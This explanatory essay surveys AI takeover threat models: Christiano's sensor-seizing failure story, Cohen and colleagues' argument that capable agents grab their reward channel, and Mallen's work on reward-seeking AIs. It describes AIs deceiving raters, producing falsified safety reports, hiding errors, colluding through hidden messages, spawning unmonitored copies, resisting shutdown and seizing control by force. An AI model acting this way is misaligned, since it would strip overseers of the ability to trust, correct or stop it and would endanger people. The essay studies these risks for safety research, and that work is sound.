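The story ends when the systems for detecting problems fail completely and the reports show no sign of it. Machines insert security flaws into sensors, disrupt communications, and destroy other sensors too quickly for anyone to notice. They seize datacenters and replace the training data with images of perfect news that will last forever. They stop or kill people who would intervene. Afterwards, everything is ideal from the machines' point of view, and humans are dead or powerless.

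Until then, the AI systems have been manipulating their raters. At the end they seize the reward channel, but they still want things to look good. Force becomes useful because people could otherwise build a new sensor, recognise a real warning, or walk into a factory and understand what they saw. The earlier fixes strengthen this motive, just as late corrections to reward did for Alex, because an AI that prevents all future investigations is safe from anything they might find.

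As in Cotra's story, an AI with a reason to use force may still have better options. If people can no longer understand anything, it may already expect excellent ratings, so force makes sense only if the remaining risk of exposure outweighs the risk that the attack fails. Seizing the sensors might also raise the ratings, since it is easier to show people a perfect world than to make one. Asked about the ending, Christiano said that machines would most likely kill people incidentally, as the easiest way to take over the sensors, or else set aside a tiny share of their resources to keep people alive and happy but powerless.

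Christiano doesn't think a last-minute alarm would have saved anyone. People could have used their existing sensors to protect or design new ones, but the AI systems doing this work would still have been optimising something people could already measure. Better oversight would have required humans to think of new dangers and recognise the real ones, and by then they were far too slow at both.

### Caveats and variants

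Christiano intended the story as one possibility, not his main forecast. In it, alignment is harder, society handles AI more competently, and the outcome is worse than he expects. He guessed that the story lay around the 10th to 20th percentile on each of these three axes. Those percentiles measure how unusual each assumption is, not how likely the whole story is. In the 2023 talk, he called the broader danger fairly plausible, at "tens of percent", but not very likely.

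In the story, about three years pass between a slightly strange world and one that AI has completely transformed. Christiano's own guess was three to thirty years. A slower change would be much less frightening because people would have more time to solve the problems. He also thought society might do worse than in the story, with AI systems committing fraud everywhere until the institutions that should correct them collapse.

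The word "outer" in the title refers to the assumption that the AI systems want exactly what training rewards, which is results that look good to people with plenty of sensors and AI advice. Christiano considers this assumption one of the least realistic parts of the story and describes two ways to change it.

In one variant, an AI identifies with a copy of itself that is being trained, and wants that copy to receive data that gives it a low loss, meaning a good score. The AI only needs to control the computers it runs on, so it doesn't have to fool every camera in the world at once. In the other variant, the AI is a schemer with some unrelated goal. It doesn't need to corrupt the sensors if it can stop people from taking back the resources it controls.

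In both variants, failure usually comes earlier than in the original story, and adding or strengthening sensors does much less to prevent it. But Christiano thinks the variants leave more room for technical solutions. For example, a developer might train an AI that never acquires the unrelated goal. In the original story, the AI systems want exactly what training rewarded, so the developer would have to find something better to reward.

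### Why no AI raises the alarm

A reader asked why an inspector AI wouldn't earn a huge reward by exposing the plan to seize the cameras. Christiano replied that if an AI could explain the danger in terms people understood, people would train some AI systems to explain risks and wouldn't need rivalry between them. The plan must therefore not look clearly bad to humans, even after someone points out every catch. It might depend on tiny machines behaving in complicated ways, or on new AI systems that only other AI systems could have designed. Testing the danger by experiment might be impossibly expensive without intuitive leaps that only machines can make.

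The way people reward warnings strengthens this reply. An inspector that predicts a small fraud can be rewarded when the fraud comes to light, but nobody will be able to reward an inspector for correctly predicting the final seizure. It can be rewarded only if it convinces people beforehand, and false warnings may be just as convincing. An honest AI would still explain the danger as well as it could, whether or not anyone rewarded it. Christiano agrees that the watchdogs in his story are misaligned, since they comfort or frighten people on request instead of telling them what is going on.

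The objection still has some merit, because people could train inspectors on thousands of smaller plots that they do understand. The story works only if this skill doesn't carry over to the last plot, or if people stop believing the inspectors before then. Christiano accepted that this was one of the main ways the story was more pessimistic than his usual view. He expected events to become incomprehensible eventually, but thought it more likely that AI systems would first have time to solve alignment or help society reorganise.

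### Why the AI systems seem to be on one side

Another reader asked why the AI systems don't fight one another as well as the humans. Christiano said that they do so constantly, mostly in ordinary ways, as when the marketing systems of McDonald's and Burger King compete for the same customers. But he said that many AI systems prefer a world in which humans are deluded, and so tend to bring one about. He had no strong view on whether they would coordinate explicitly. Although the two burger chains compete for customers, both could report a record year if nobody could check the figures.

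This shared interest doesn't explain why the systems would all move at once. Richard Ngo raised the problem in a comment on the 2019 post, whose second part is about AI systems that seek influence for its own sake. He argued that the systems with the most influence have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they should police each other. He added that the world might not recover if every world leader launched a coup on the same day, but that doesn't make it likely. Wei Dai replied that moving at once might not take much coordination, since many Chinese commanders had become warlords at around the same time.

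Christiano's 2023 talk gives a fuller answer. If AI systems could take over only by acting together, it makes sense for each to join in only if it expects the others to. As before a human revolt, there are then two stable situations: either every AI behaves well because the others would crush it if it didn't, or none does because none expects the others to stop it. A war could push the world from the first situation to the second by making it harder for people to notice problems or respond to them. A few early defections could do the same if they convinced other systems that humans were losing control. Fewer defections would be enough if a joint takeover were easier.

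This makes a sudden seizure possible without a long conspiracy, but only if many AI systems have similar flaws. If enough powerful systems cared about honesty or their owners' wishes, they could preserve the good situation. Christiano expects similar flaws because developers may build their most capable systems in similar ways.

### What alignment research does in the meantime

Christiano said that researchers in the story do use AI to make AI more trustworthy. Huge amounts of work go into alignment, and developers train their AI systems with methods such as having systems criticise each other's proposals, or with better ones. These methods don't solve the underlying problem, and some of the AI-written research may only look good. He thought there was a reasonable chance that alignment would be this hard, but the story assumes this difficulty without arguing for it.

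Success would not require a technical breakthrough. A reader suggested using AI negotiators to arrange an international halt while people could still understand the danger, and AI-designed surveillance to enforce it. Christiano saw no reason this couldn't work, and said it might be the easiest way to avoid the failure he had described.

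## The formal case that a capable agent seizes its reward

In Cotra's and Christiano's stories, people misjudge what AI systems have done, and the systems learn to exploit those mistakes. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue that a sufficiently capable agent would seize its reward even if the ratings were never wrong. They analyse an idealised agent rather than tell a story, and they set out the assumptions that lead to this conclusion.

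The formal argument concerns an agent that observes its reward, learns how its actions affect later rewards, and picks the actions it expects to bring the most reward over a long time. A model trained by RLHF, by contrast, may never observe its reward.

The paper describes an agent that interferes with its own reward, so that the reward no longer tracks what people meant it to measure. Researchers sometimes call this wireheading, a word that recalls experiments in the 1950s in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains through implanted wires.

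### A magic box and a camera

Suppose a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly measures how good the world is, as a fraction of how good it could be. An engineer points a camera at the box, a program reads the digits in the picture, and the agent receives the result as its reward. Michael Cohen, the paper's lead author, explains in Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* that nobody has a convincing way to turn the instruction "make the world better" into a program for choosing actions. Some physical process therefore has to carry information about the goal to the agent.

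The agent can explain its past rewards in at least two ways. Its reward may equal the number on the box (the "distal" hypothesis, meaning far from the agent) or the number the camera sees (the "proximal" hypothesis, meaning close to it). An agent convinced of the distal hypothesis would try to improve the world, though Cohen concedes it might seek power to do so. An agent convinced of the proximal hypothesis would expect just as much reward from showing the camera a 1.

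Experience can't separate the two as long as the camera has a clear view of the box. By Bayes' rule, the odds change like this:

new odds of proximal to distal = old odds × P(data | proximal) / P(data | distal)

Both hypotheses predict every past reward equally well, so the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. No amount of further good work and accurate rewards would change them.

To find out which hypothesis is true, the agent has to make the number on the box differ from the number the camera sees. Suppose the box displays 0.6, and the agent puts a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. The distal hypothesis predicts a reward of 0.6 and the proximal hypothesis predicts 1. The agent receives 1, so the distal hypothesis is false. This result was almost certain, because the reward reaches the agent only through the camera. Cohen and his co-authors conclude that no observation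 can refute the idea that sending the reward was itself what pleased people.

People could try to teach the agent otherwise by holding up the paper themselves and pressing a button to mark the resulting reward as invalid. But a modified proximal hypothesis, that reward equals what the camera sees whenever nobody is pressing the button, would still fit all the data. Cohen thinks enough complications like this might make the proximal hypothesis too complex for the agent to consider likely, and would like researchers to find out whether they do.

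### When the test is worth its cost

An agent that cares only about reward will run an experiment only if it expects the knowledge to bring it more reward. Cohen and Hutter, in an article republished by The Decoder, trace this kind of decision to the pathologist William Thompson, who asked in 1933 how to divide patients between two untested treatments to cure the most people. Giving some patients what may be the worse treatment is worthwhile if many later patients benefit from the knowledge.

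For the agent, let p be the probability it gives to the proximal hypothesis, g the extra reward per step it would get by controlling the camera, T the number of steps it has left, and c the reward it expects to lose by testing. The test pays if:

p × g × T > c

Suppose honest work would earn 0.8 per step and a secure hold on the camera would earn 1, so that g is 0.2. If the agent thinks the proximal hypothesis has one chance in a thousand and has a million steps left, the test is worth 200 points. A test that takes ten steps loses at most 10 points, so the agent should run it. With only a thousand steps left, the test is worth 0.2 points, and the agent should leave the camera alone. The same is true if it has a million steps left but gives the proximal hypothesis only one chance in a billion.

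The test also risks somebody noticing the piece of paper and switching the agent off, which would lose it about 800,000 points of honest reward. In this example, the test is worthwhile only if that risk is below about 1 in 4,000. A longer future doesn't help much, because it raises both the value of the knowledge and the loss from being caught. The argument therefore works only if the agent can find a test that people won't notice or won't mind, and Cohen expects a brilliant agent to find one.

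### The six assumptions

1. The agent forms hypotheses about its surroundings, including where its reward comes from, at least as well as a person would. Cohen imagines an agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another, fifty times each. To do well, it has to work out early in each game what earns points. Without this assumption, the agent might never think of the proximal hypothesis and might just repeat whatever had worked before.
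2. The agent plans rationally under uncertainty, and so pays for information that is worth more than it costs. Without this, it might think of both hypotheses but never investigate. Cohen has designed an agent like this in theory, so he doesn't treat the assumption as inevitable.
3. The agent doesn't start with an overwhelming bias against the proximal hypothesis. A chess program probably would, because a world consisting of a chessboard is much simpler than a world in which a computer on Earth simulates one. Such a program would just try to win. But an agent that works in the real world has to understand cameras and computers anyway, so the proximal hypothesis adds little complexity.
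4. The agent can test the hypotheses cheaply. If it can't, it has to act without knowing which is right, and may go on serving the goal that people intended.
5. If nobody can find a theoretical reason why something is impossible, an agent with a wide enough range of actions can probably do it. The achievement in question is gaining lasting control of the reward. Without this assumption, the agent might want to control the signal but have no way of doing so.
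6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a less capable opponent whenever winning is possible. Without this, people might defeat an attempted takeover, and an agent that expected to lose would have reason not to try.

The first four assumptions give the agent a motive to control its reward signal, and the last two give it the means. The sixth is demanding enough that Cohen doesn't expect AI at merely human level to satisfy it, and Cohen makes no claim about how long it would take to get from there to a dangerous agent.

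### From a piece of paper to a fortress

The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* gives a version of the example in which an agent gets reward when its camera detects a smile. The agent glues a photograph of a smiling person over the lens. This alone harms nobody, but the agent is then hooked on its reward like a heroin addict, with its judgement unimpaired, and to keep the camera fooled it might kill anyone who could remove the photograph.

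The agent has to protect the camera from comets and cosmic rays as well as people, and it can never make the risk exactly zero. Suppose it has a 1 − 10⁻⁶ chance of getting the maximum reward for the next million years. If a stronger fortress would raise that to 1 − 10⁻⁷, the agent should build it, and then look for a way to reduce the risk further. Humans dislike spending energy for such a tiny benefit, but Cohen points out that the agent has no such dislike unless somebody builds it in. He and Hutter conclude that the agent would compete with humanity for every joule of usable energy on Earth, including the energy people need to grow food.

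Cohen's interviewers asked why the agent wouldn't take an easier route, such as changing a line of its own code so that the reward always reads 1. Cohen replied that the agent would still have to stop people from undoing the change or shutting down the computer. Cotra makes a similar point about edited rewards. Cohen also doubts that a smaller seizure would come first, because people would notice and switch the agent off.

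One critic of the paper accepted that advanced agents might interfere with their rewards, but couldn't see how catastrophe followed from the six assumptions alone. The argument does need more than the listed assumptions make explicit. The idealised agent must also care about the distant future and pursue even tiny improvements in its chances of keeping its reward. An agent that ignored any risk below one in a million would eventually stop building defences.

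Developers might try to make the agent stop by penalizing it for the energy it uses. But if the penalty were deducted from its reward, an agent that controlled its reward could remove the penalty too. Developers would have to build the penalty into the way the agent plans, and Cohen thinks it is unclear how to do that.

### Where raters come in

If a person replaces the magic box and types in how satisfied she is with the world, the agent has more hypotheses to consider. Its reward might track the actual state of the world, her beliefs about it, the rating she types, or the number the computer stores.

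An agent can lie to its rater to test whether its reward depends on the actual state of the world. If it fools her into thinking that the world has improved and its reward rises, the reward doesn't depend on the world's actual state, but it may still depend on what she believes. To find out, the agent has to change the rating without changing her mind, for example by typing a number in her place. An agent that has only deceived its raters hasn't yet learned that it can get reward without them.

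Persuasion can also corrupt a rating that people think they control. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* mentions an algorithm that asks a user for a secret password and is indirectly rewarded when the user enters it correctly. The algorithm therefore has a reason to tell the user the password, and once it does, a correct entry no longer proves anything, even though the user still types it.

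If the agent were convinced that its reward depended on the rater's satisfaction, it would have some reason not to use force, since she probably wouldn't be satisfied with a world that it had conquered. This protects her only if she would find out about the conquest, and it doesn't discourage the agent from telling her lies that make her happier.

The agent's preference for force over persuasion comes from its long future together with the fifth and sixth assumptions. The first four don't produce it, because both force and persuasion can raise the number. A rater who believes the agent today may change her mind, fall ill or lose her job to someone more sceptical. If only the typed number matters, the agent can remove all these risks by guarding the keyboard and keeping her away from it. And if it is certain to win any fight, it loses little by taking over. For a weaker agent, or one that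 couldn't reach the keyboard, the same reasoning might favour continued deception.

*Reward button alignment* examines a plan in which a human presses a button to reward an AI for tasks such as writing an app or improving a solar cell, and the AI comes to crave the button. The post concludes that the AI would want to seize the button and wipe out humanity to stop anyone from turning it off, if it could.

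The seizure may still start with persuasion. Cohen thinks that requiring a human to approve every action would add almost no safety against a very advanced agent, because secretly gaining power already requires actions that don't look suspicious. For instance, the agent might convince someone to run a program that creates a helper agent, after which it would be too late to switch off the original.

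He cites an informal role-play from 2002 in which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky played an AI and persuaded two of three people to give it more access to the world, though all three had expected to refuse. Three games between humans are weak evidence about AI, but they suggest that people overestimate how well they can resist persuasion.

### Ways out, and Cohen's doubts about them

The argument does not apply to an agent that violates one of its assumptions. Even using figures he calls optimistic, Cohen estimates at most a 10% chance that every dangerously capable agent built by incautious developers would happen to violate one.

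Developers could build a myopic agent, which cares only about the next reward or the next hour. Experiments would use up too much of that time, and an hour is too short to conquer the world. But if the agent could break the clock that marks the end of the hour, its hour might never end. Whether an hour is short enough would then depend on how long it takes to break the clock. Cohen is nervous about letting such agents look much further ahead.

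Cohen prefers to combine myopia with a sealed room. A human operator sits inside with the agent, reads its text and gives it rewards. The episode ends before the door opens, or as soon as a sensor detects a possible leak, so the agent gains nothing from events outside. The agent could still persuade the operator to reward false answers. He calls this bad but not a disaster, because the damage would be limited to the operator's brain and developers could keep adjusting the system until it gave useful answers.

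This agent would have no way to seize the channel, but it could still manipulate its rater. The operator could leave the room with a false belief and cause harm by acting on it, though the agent would have no reason to aim for that. The room also limits the agent's usefulness to what an operator can understand, and Cohen doesn't expect many developers to use this setup unless the law requires it.

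Cohen's favourite option is imitation learning. An imitator predicts what a human would do and does it, and since no human has ever taken over the world, a takeover would be an obvious prediction error. Some safety researchers counter that a very advanced predictor might make errors on purpose to gain power. Cohen isn't persuaded, but he worries that developers won't be content with human-level performance.

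Quantilization is a compromise between imitating and maximising. A quantilizer chooses from the best-scoring part, say the top tenth, of the things a human might do. But a good imitator is sometimes unsure what a human would do. Suppose it gives a takeover plan a one-in-a-million chance, only because it can't rule the plan out. If that plan scores best and a quantilizer chooses from the top trillionth, the quantilizer will always choose it, because the plan is a million times more probable than the whole slice. A better imitator might ask for another human demonstration when it is unsure.

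The penalty in RLHF for drifting too far from the starting model works similarly to quantilization. Cohen sees some hope in it, but OpenAI has tuned the penalty for the best performance, and he expects developers to weaken it as reinforcement learning improves.

A risk-averse agent considers many models of the world that fit its experience and judges each plan by the model that predicts the worst result. Some plausible model will predict disaster for a plan as novel as taking over the world, so the agent avoids it. When every option looks bad, the agent lets a human mentor act and learns from the result. In theory, it eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor, and how much more it would earn depends on how pessimistic it is. Cohen told the podcast Hear This Idea that he was having trouble making a practical version work.

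Inverse reinforcement learning replaces rewards with observations of human behaviour, from which the agent infers what people want. But the agent may infer that people act as they do in order to have human-like actions recorded in its computer. It would then take over the computer to keep such recordings coming. Cohen thinks this hypothesis may be easier to dismiss in advance than the corresponding hypothesis about reward, but doesn't consider the problem solved.

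Everitt and colleagues offer a different remedy for agents that tamper with the inputs to their reward function. Cohen objects that this remedy works only if the agent already has an accurate model of its environment, which nobody can write for the real world.

Cohen later added another exception that the paper had missed. If an agent knows that it will never see another reward, it cannot use experiments to learn which hypothesis is right. It should then hedge by showing the camera a 1 and guarding it, while also working to raise the number on the box. A capable enough agent could do nearly as well at both, which would leave people with a very good world. But the agent could no longer correct its understanding of its goal, and Cohen expects developers to want agents that keep learning.

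### Objections and replies

Like one of Cotra's readers, Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reinforcement learning doesn't in general produce agents that pursue reward. A later note limits the post to methods that adjust a model's behaviour directly, without planning from a learned model of the world. The post therefore doesn't contradict the claim about Cohen's idealised planner, but it does challenge Cohen's wider claim that any very capable agent trained by reinforcement learning would act like that planner.

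Cohen replies that an agent can't do well in a series of unfamiliar video games without treating the score as evidence of what it should be doing. One critic answers that a player can use the score this way and still not want points from cheating. That seems right, so the first assumption requires an agent that is clever enough to think of the proximal hypothesis and also wants whatever the test reveals to be the source of its reward.

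Cohen argues that other AI systems would have no reason to stop the takeover if they were also built to maximise reward, because the most capable agent could offer them maximum reward forever in return for not interfering. Two equally capable agents could share the same defences against comets. Developers could reward one agent for thwarting the other, but Cohen thinks this would last only until one of them gained an advantage. As with Christiano's joint takeover, the bargain works only if the other systems share the flaw. An imitator or a risk-averse agent wouldn't have the same reason to accept, though it might be too weak to prevent the takeover.

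The Straight Dope's *What are the chances artificial intelligence will destroy humanity?* (2023) complains that Cohen offers reasoning but no evidence. That is a fair description of the paper, which is about agents that didn't exist. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) extends the worry about deceiving humans and thwarting their control to long-term planning agents in general. It argues that tests of sufficiently capable ones probably wouldn't reveal the danger, and therefore proposes that governments forbid developers to build such agents. Researchers can still test parts of the argument on weaker systems, such as whether a model thinks about where its reward comes from and whether it tries to find out.

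## The case that seeking high ratings gives little reason to take over

Cohen's idealised agent plans over a very long future and pursues even tiny improvements in its odds of keeping its reward. An AI that seeks only a good rating for this afternoon's work might be much less dangerous. If it can get a 9 for the payment page by claiming to have run a test that it skipped, taking over the world would be a far more roundabout way to get the same 9. Such an AI could keep deceiving its raters for a long time without trying to overpower them.

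Alex Mallen, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, set out this case in several essays in 2026. Mallen concludes that an AI seeking ratings is safer than a schemer, but still expects AIs that seek ratings to eventually cause humans to lose control.

### Fitness-seekers, and doubts that they will arise

In January, Mallen argued in Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* that reward-seekers belong to a larger family of AIs that want to do well in training or selection, which Mallen calls fitness-seekers by analogy with evolutionary fitness. A reward-seeker wants high reward on the current episode, while an influence-seeker wants its own way of thinking to survive selection, so that it is the one doing the work when the company deploys the model. An influence-seeker will give up reward now if that helps it survive.

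Reward-seeking motives are plausible because they are simple and help on every task, so training has many chances to strengthen them. A schemer's goal also gives it a reason to do well on every task, but the schemer has to remember that doing well is only a means to that goal. If it never acts on that thought during training, the thought may fade, leaving an AI that seeks reward for its own sake.

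Some people doubt that training produces any such general motive. Mallen acknowledges in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* that a collection of narrow habits could earn just as much reward, especially if developers use only a few kinds of reward function. For example, one habit might pass software tests and another might score well with the reward model. Pretraining may also give a model a character that keeps it from ever trying the tricks that earn the most reward. One reader questioned whether wanting to do well makes good behaviour any easier to learn, since the AI still has to learn what doing well involves. Another critic expects AIs to pursue reward more readily as a means to other goals than for its own sake, which would make them schemers.

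Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence against the patchwork view in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They trained copies of a model on invented documents that gave the copies opposite beliefs about what the grader rewards. The model was a version of OpenAI's o3 from late in its reinforcement learning, without safety training. Copies that believed the grader rewarded finishing the task broke an explicit promise of honesty 87% of the time, compared with 9% for copies that believed it rewarded honesty. For a version from earlier in training, the figures were 40% and 24%.

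Habits that don't depend on the grader wouldn't explain this difference. But the experiment can't distinguish an AI that wants reward for its own sake from one that wants it as a means to another goal, so the second critic could still be right.

### Cheap wants and short plans

Mallen's main reason for optimism, developed in Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* in May, is that people can often satisfy a fitness-seeker while giving up almost nothing. Storing a rating of 10 in a database, for example, takes nothing away from anyone. A schemer that wants as many paperclips as possible throughout the universe is much harder to satisfy. In a 2023 report on schemers, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith contrasts that kind of AI with one whose goal is to make between three and five paperclips before 5 p.m. today. The second AI can get more than 99% of what it wants without a destructive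 grab for power.

Fitness-seekers are also selfish. A reward-seeker gains nothing from a coup that rewards only another copy working on another task, and it would expose the plotters if that earned it a better rating. It has little reason to sabotage future safety work either, since the benefits would come too late for it.

A reward-seeker also would not deliberately hide its abilities on a task that people can check. In Carlsmith's example, people ask an AI to hack a computer and make a blue banana appear on the screen. They can see whether the banana appears, so a reward-seeker does its best to produce one. A schemer might fail on purpose to keep people from learning what it can do.

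This selfishness should make reward-seekers noticeable. They can't wait years for a better opportunity, because they only care about the current episode. One that is failing at a task may try a brazen trick to save its rating, and may not mind if somebody discovers the trick next month. Mallen therefore expects developers to see strong evidence of misalignment before such an AI becomes powerful enough to take over. The developers might not know whether they have found a reward-seeker or a schemer, since a schemer may also cheat to keep its ratings up.

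### Honest tests

Developers could look for this evidence with an honest test, an idea that Carlsmith credits to Karnofsky. They would tell the AI the truth and give it a reason to reveal what it wants. For example, they might put the AI in an isolated container, give it real control over its weights and training, and see whether it sets its own reward to the maximum. An ordinary trap instead tricks the AI into thinking that it has a chance to escape, and a clever AI may recognise the trick.

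The AI would understand that taking the reward might persuade the company not to deploy it. A pure reward-seeker should take it anyway, because it doesn't care what happens afterwards. An influence-seeker would refuse to protect its future. A schemer would probably refuse too if it expected to gain more by waiting, and developers wouldn't know what to offer it instead.

Developers therefore learn much more when an AI takes the reward than when it refuses. An AI that refuses may be honest, may be protecting its future, or may be a reward-seeker that doesn't believe the offer. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* explains why disbelief would be reasonable. People routinely lie to AI systems when testing them, and developers control much of what the systems see and believe. An AI might expect engineers to stop it as soon as it touched the reward,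 then train it not to do so again.

Mallen suggests that developers build a reputation for honesty or train the AI to trust them, but isn't confident that either would work. Developers could also keep some of their best checks out of training and use them only to find cheating that training missed. These checks have limits too. In one example from Højmark and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between the grader's wishes and the user's as a test, and sided with the user.

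### Training away the warning signs

Mallen describes a triple bind for developers who find that their AI is misaligned: they can deploy it anyway, train harder against the warning signs, or lose the race. Many would probably train harder, as Magma does in Cotra's story, where punishment selects for patient AIs.

If developers train on something too close to an honest test, a reward-seeker may learn not to believe such tests, or it may become an influence-seeker. Mallen imagines an AI that has always pursued reward and now sees that developers will remove it if it takes the reward. It would be quite natural for that AI to start caring about survival instead.

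Even without further training, selection can change the mix of AIs that remain. Suppose a company trains 100 AIs, of which 60 are reward-seekers, 5 are influence-seekers and 35 are honest. A test catches 90% of the reward-seekers and none of the others. Of the 46 AIs that pass, 35 are honest, which is a large improvement, but the share of influence-seekers has also risen from 5% to about 11%.

The result is much worse if training rarely produces an honest AI. With 90 reward-seekers, 5 influence-seekers and 5 honest AIs, 19 would pass the test, but only 5 of those would be honest and another 5 would be influence-seekers. A passed test is therefore more reassuring the more often training produces honest AIs. If developers respond to each failure with more training, they may turn some of the reward-seekers into AIs that the test can't catch.

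Keeping the tests separate from training doesn't fully solve this. Other changes to training might teach the AI to recognise tests, and Mallen thinks this happened to some extent with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Developers would have to find out whether a change improved the test results and why.

This does not make hidden misalignment inevitable. Visible misbehaviour could persuade people to pause or to spend much more on safety, and Mallen thinks the extra spending, used wisely, could produce AIs that really are safe. But people may get used to misbehaviour that worsens gradually, or mistake it for ordinary obedience. In this version of the story, people know something is wrong and decide to use the AI anyway.

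### Four routes to disaster

Mallen describes four ways fitness-seekers could lead to a catastrophe. The last is the only one in which they seize control to get the ratings or other success they wanted all along.

The most immediate danger is Potemkin work, which looks good to reviewers but is unsound. Suppose a company asks an AI whether a new training method will make its next model safe. The AI runs the checks that reviewers are likely to repeat, leaves out unfavorable results and writes a convincing report. The company then trains a more powerful model with a method that doesn't work. The first AI manipulates its raters but never seizes control of anything. The disaster comes from the next model, which may have goals quite different from high ratings.

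Carlsmith compares work done to get high ratings to software that a programmer writes to impress a boss who knows nothing about programming. A schemer's work might be more like software that secretly steals the boss's money. The boss may miss the problem in either case, but only the second program is meant to cause a particular harm.

Potemkin work is dangerous because it probably slows safety research more than it slows AI progress. Researchers can measure whether a new model does better on a benchmark, but they can't easily tell whether a plan for controlling future models is sound. Mallen concedes that AIs may also do safety research badly because they lack the skill. And if safety depends mainly on giving humans more time, AIs too sloppy to speed up AI progress might help. Fitness-seekers should at least respond quickly to better grading, because they mostly need to learn what now earns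 a high score.

Another route is instability, in which an AI's motives change while it works. Mallen's example of a stray character trait spreading is the period when Grok, xAI's chatbot, often called itself "MechaHitler" on X. A more dangerous trait might begin with one copy of an AI that has an extremely ambitious task. The copy hides a mistake, then hides the cover-up, until it has a strong reason to keep people from investigating. If the copies share a memory, it could write its new aim there for the others to adopt.

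Reward-seekers may be especially vulnerable to this because a company might not train them after deployment. An AI that wants reward and discovers that nobody is calculating it might act as if it were still in training, fall back on other habits, or reason its way to a new goal. A copy that acquires a long-term goal has reason to spread it, while a copy that wants only immediate reward has little reason to spread anything. If the new goal prevails, the AI may seize the reward channel to stop people from changing it, rather than to get a high rating.

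In the third route, which Mallen calls manipulation, somebody manipulates the AI rather than the raters. If an AI's developers can please it easily, their enemies can too. For instance, one ambitious copy of the AI could leave a hidden message promising top ratings to all the copies that helped it take over. The other copies might well believe the promise if the takeover looked likely to succeed, since the winner would need very few resources to keep it.

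The bribe might not require a message. Whoever holds power years from now could look through old records and reward the AIs that had helped them, and an AI that foresaw this might help whichever side it expected to win. Mallen finds this plausible but quite uncertain. A briber who promises ratings has to gain control of them to deliver, so this route can end in a seizure of the reward channel. The AI would then be serving the briber's ambition in exchange for ratings.

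The remaining route, outcome enforcement, does lead from wanting good ratings to taking them by force. Suppose earlier AIs have filled a company with false reports, so its managers no longer know what is going on. A new AI wants its good ratings to continue next year, but the company is building far more powerful systems and may stop caring what this one wants. The AI could trust the managers, or it could take control of the project while the false reports hide what it is doing. Once it is sure it can win, taking control may be the more reliable choice, even though the managers could easily have given it the ratings.

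Mallen shares some of the doubt that an AI would take over the world for reward on one episode. But a smaller offence might lead to takeover indirectly. An AI might start unmonitored copies of itself on the company's computers just to look around without supervision. Humans will then find out while they can still respond, unless somebody prevents it, and the unmonitored copies have time and computing power to work out how. Christiano doubted that AI systems would move steadily from small offences to large ones, but an AI that already has something to hide has a new reason to go further.

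Mallen isn't sure that AIs capable of taking over will still be fitness-seekers, since competition and reflection may have given them longer-term aims. The third and fourth routes would then matter less, because they depend on the AI still wanting something that takes few resources to provide.

### Paying the AI to cooperate

If a fitness-seeker wants something developers can easily provide, they could keep providing it for as long as the AI appears to cooperate. Mallen calls this satiation. In Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, published in March, Mallen compares the AI's wants to hunger. Hunger doesn't make people dangerous, but most people would lie or steal if they had no other way to eat.

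Developers would first try to find out what the AI wants by offering it real choices. They might look for a payment that it values as much as a 99% chance of the best cheap thing they could give it. They would then pay this for every task unless they caught the AI undermining their control. If failing or getting caught is worth nothing to the AI, it should keep cooperating as long as:

p < 0.99 × q

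Here p is the AI's estimate of the chance that a takeover would succeed, and q is its confidence that developers will keep rewarding it. An AI that was certain of the reward would attempt a takeover only if it put the chance of success above 99%. If it thought there was only a 60% chance that developers would keep rewarding it, a chance of success just over 59% would be enough. The developers' reputation therefore matters about as much as the size of the reward.

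Cotra argued that Magma couldn't give Alex the maximum reward for everything, because training would stop working. Mallen avoids this by giving Alex the reward it wants without using that reward to train the deployed model. In a retelling of Cotra's story, Alex wants developers to calculate a weight update using a reward of 1, but doesn't care whether they use the updated model. They can calculate the update and leave the deployed model unchanged. They also add a small bonus for good work. This solution is much less useful if the company keeps training Alex on its daily work, because the same rewards then have to both satisfy Alex and train it.

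Satiation might also reduce Potemkin work. If an AI mostly wants to help but has learned to chase ratings, a guaranteed rating could free it to concentrate on the problem. Mallen thinks this is the most promising use of satiation, especially for AIs that can't yet take over but already do important safety research. Developers could leave out the bonus for such work, so the AI has no reason to wonder what would impress them.

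Giving an AI the ratings it wants could make it more dangerous if it also wants power. Suppose 90% of an AI's motivation is a wish for ratings and 10% is a wish for power. Once developers have satisfied its wish for ratings, the wish for power may direct nearly everything it does. The AI would still fear losing its ratings if it were caught seeking power, which would make it more cautious than an AI that wanted only power. But developers would want good evidence that an AI had no hidden wish for power before they started giving it those ratings, and detecting such a wish is already one of the hardest problems in AI safety.

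A satisfied AI might also stop trying. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) describes small reinforcement-learning agents that received a limited extra reward for relieving an artificial need. In both tasks tested, the agents relieved the need and left the task unsolved, although solving it would have earned them more reward. They solved the task again when relief carried a modest penalty. These agents could satisfy themselves, whereas Mallen's AIs would depend on developers to satisfy them, so the experiments only suggest what might go wrong.

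Mallen expects some loss of effort but thinks a little training might restore it, unless the training also makes the AI harder to satisfy. If the AI does become lazy, that would be somewhat reassuring, because an AI that no longer works hard to earn a small bonus probably isn't pursuing reward ruthlessly enough to take over to get it.

Finding out what the AI wants may be the biggest practical obstacle. Mallen tried a version of the procedure on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, offering either a guaranteed $50 donation to charity, plus $5 for good work, or a 90% chance of whatever cheap thing it wanted most. The model reluctantly chose between the options in one attempt and refused both in the other, and it generally denied having preferences of this kind. Mallen donated the $55 anyway. Two conversations are too few to show whether the model was being truthful or thought that admitting to such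 preferences would look bad.

AIs that seek influence would be harder to satisfy than AIs that seek high ratings. A company might satisfy an influence-seeker by letting it review code alongside other AIs, but if it wanted to do the company's most important work, agreeing would give it the power that makes it dangerous.

### Whether one unsatisfied want is enough

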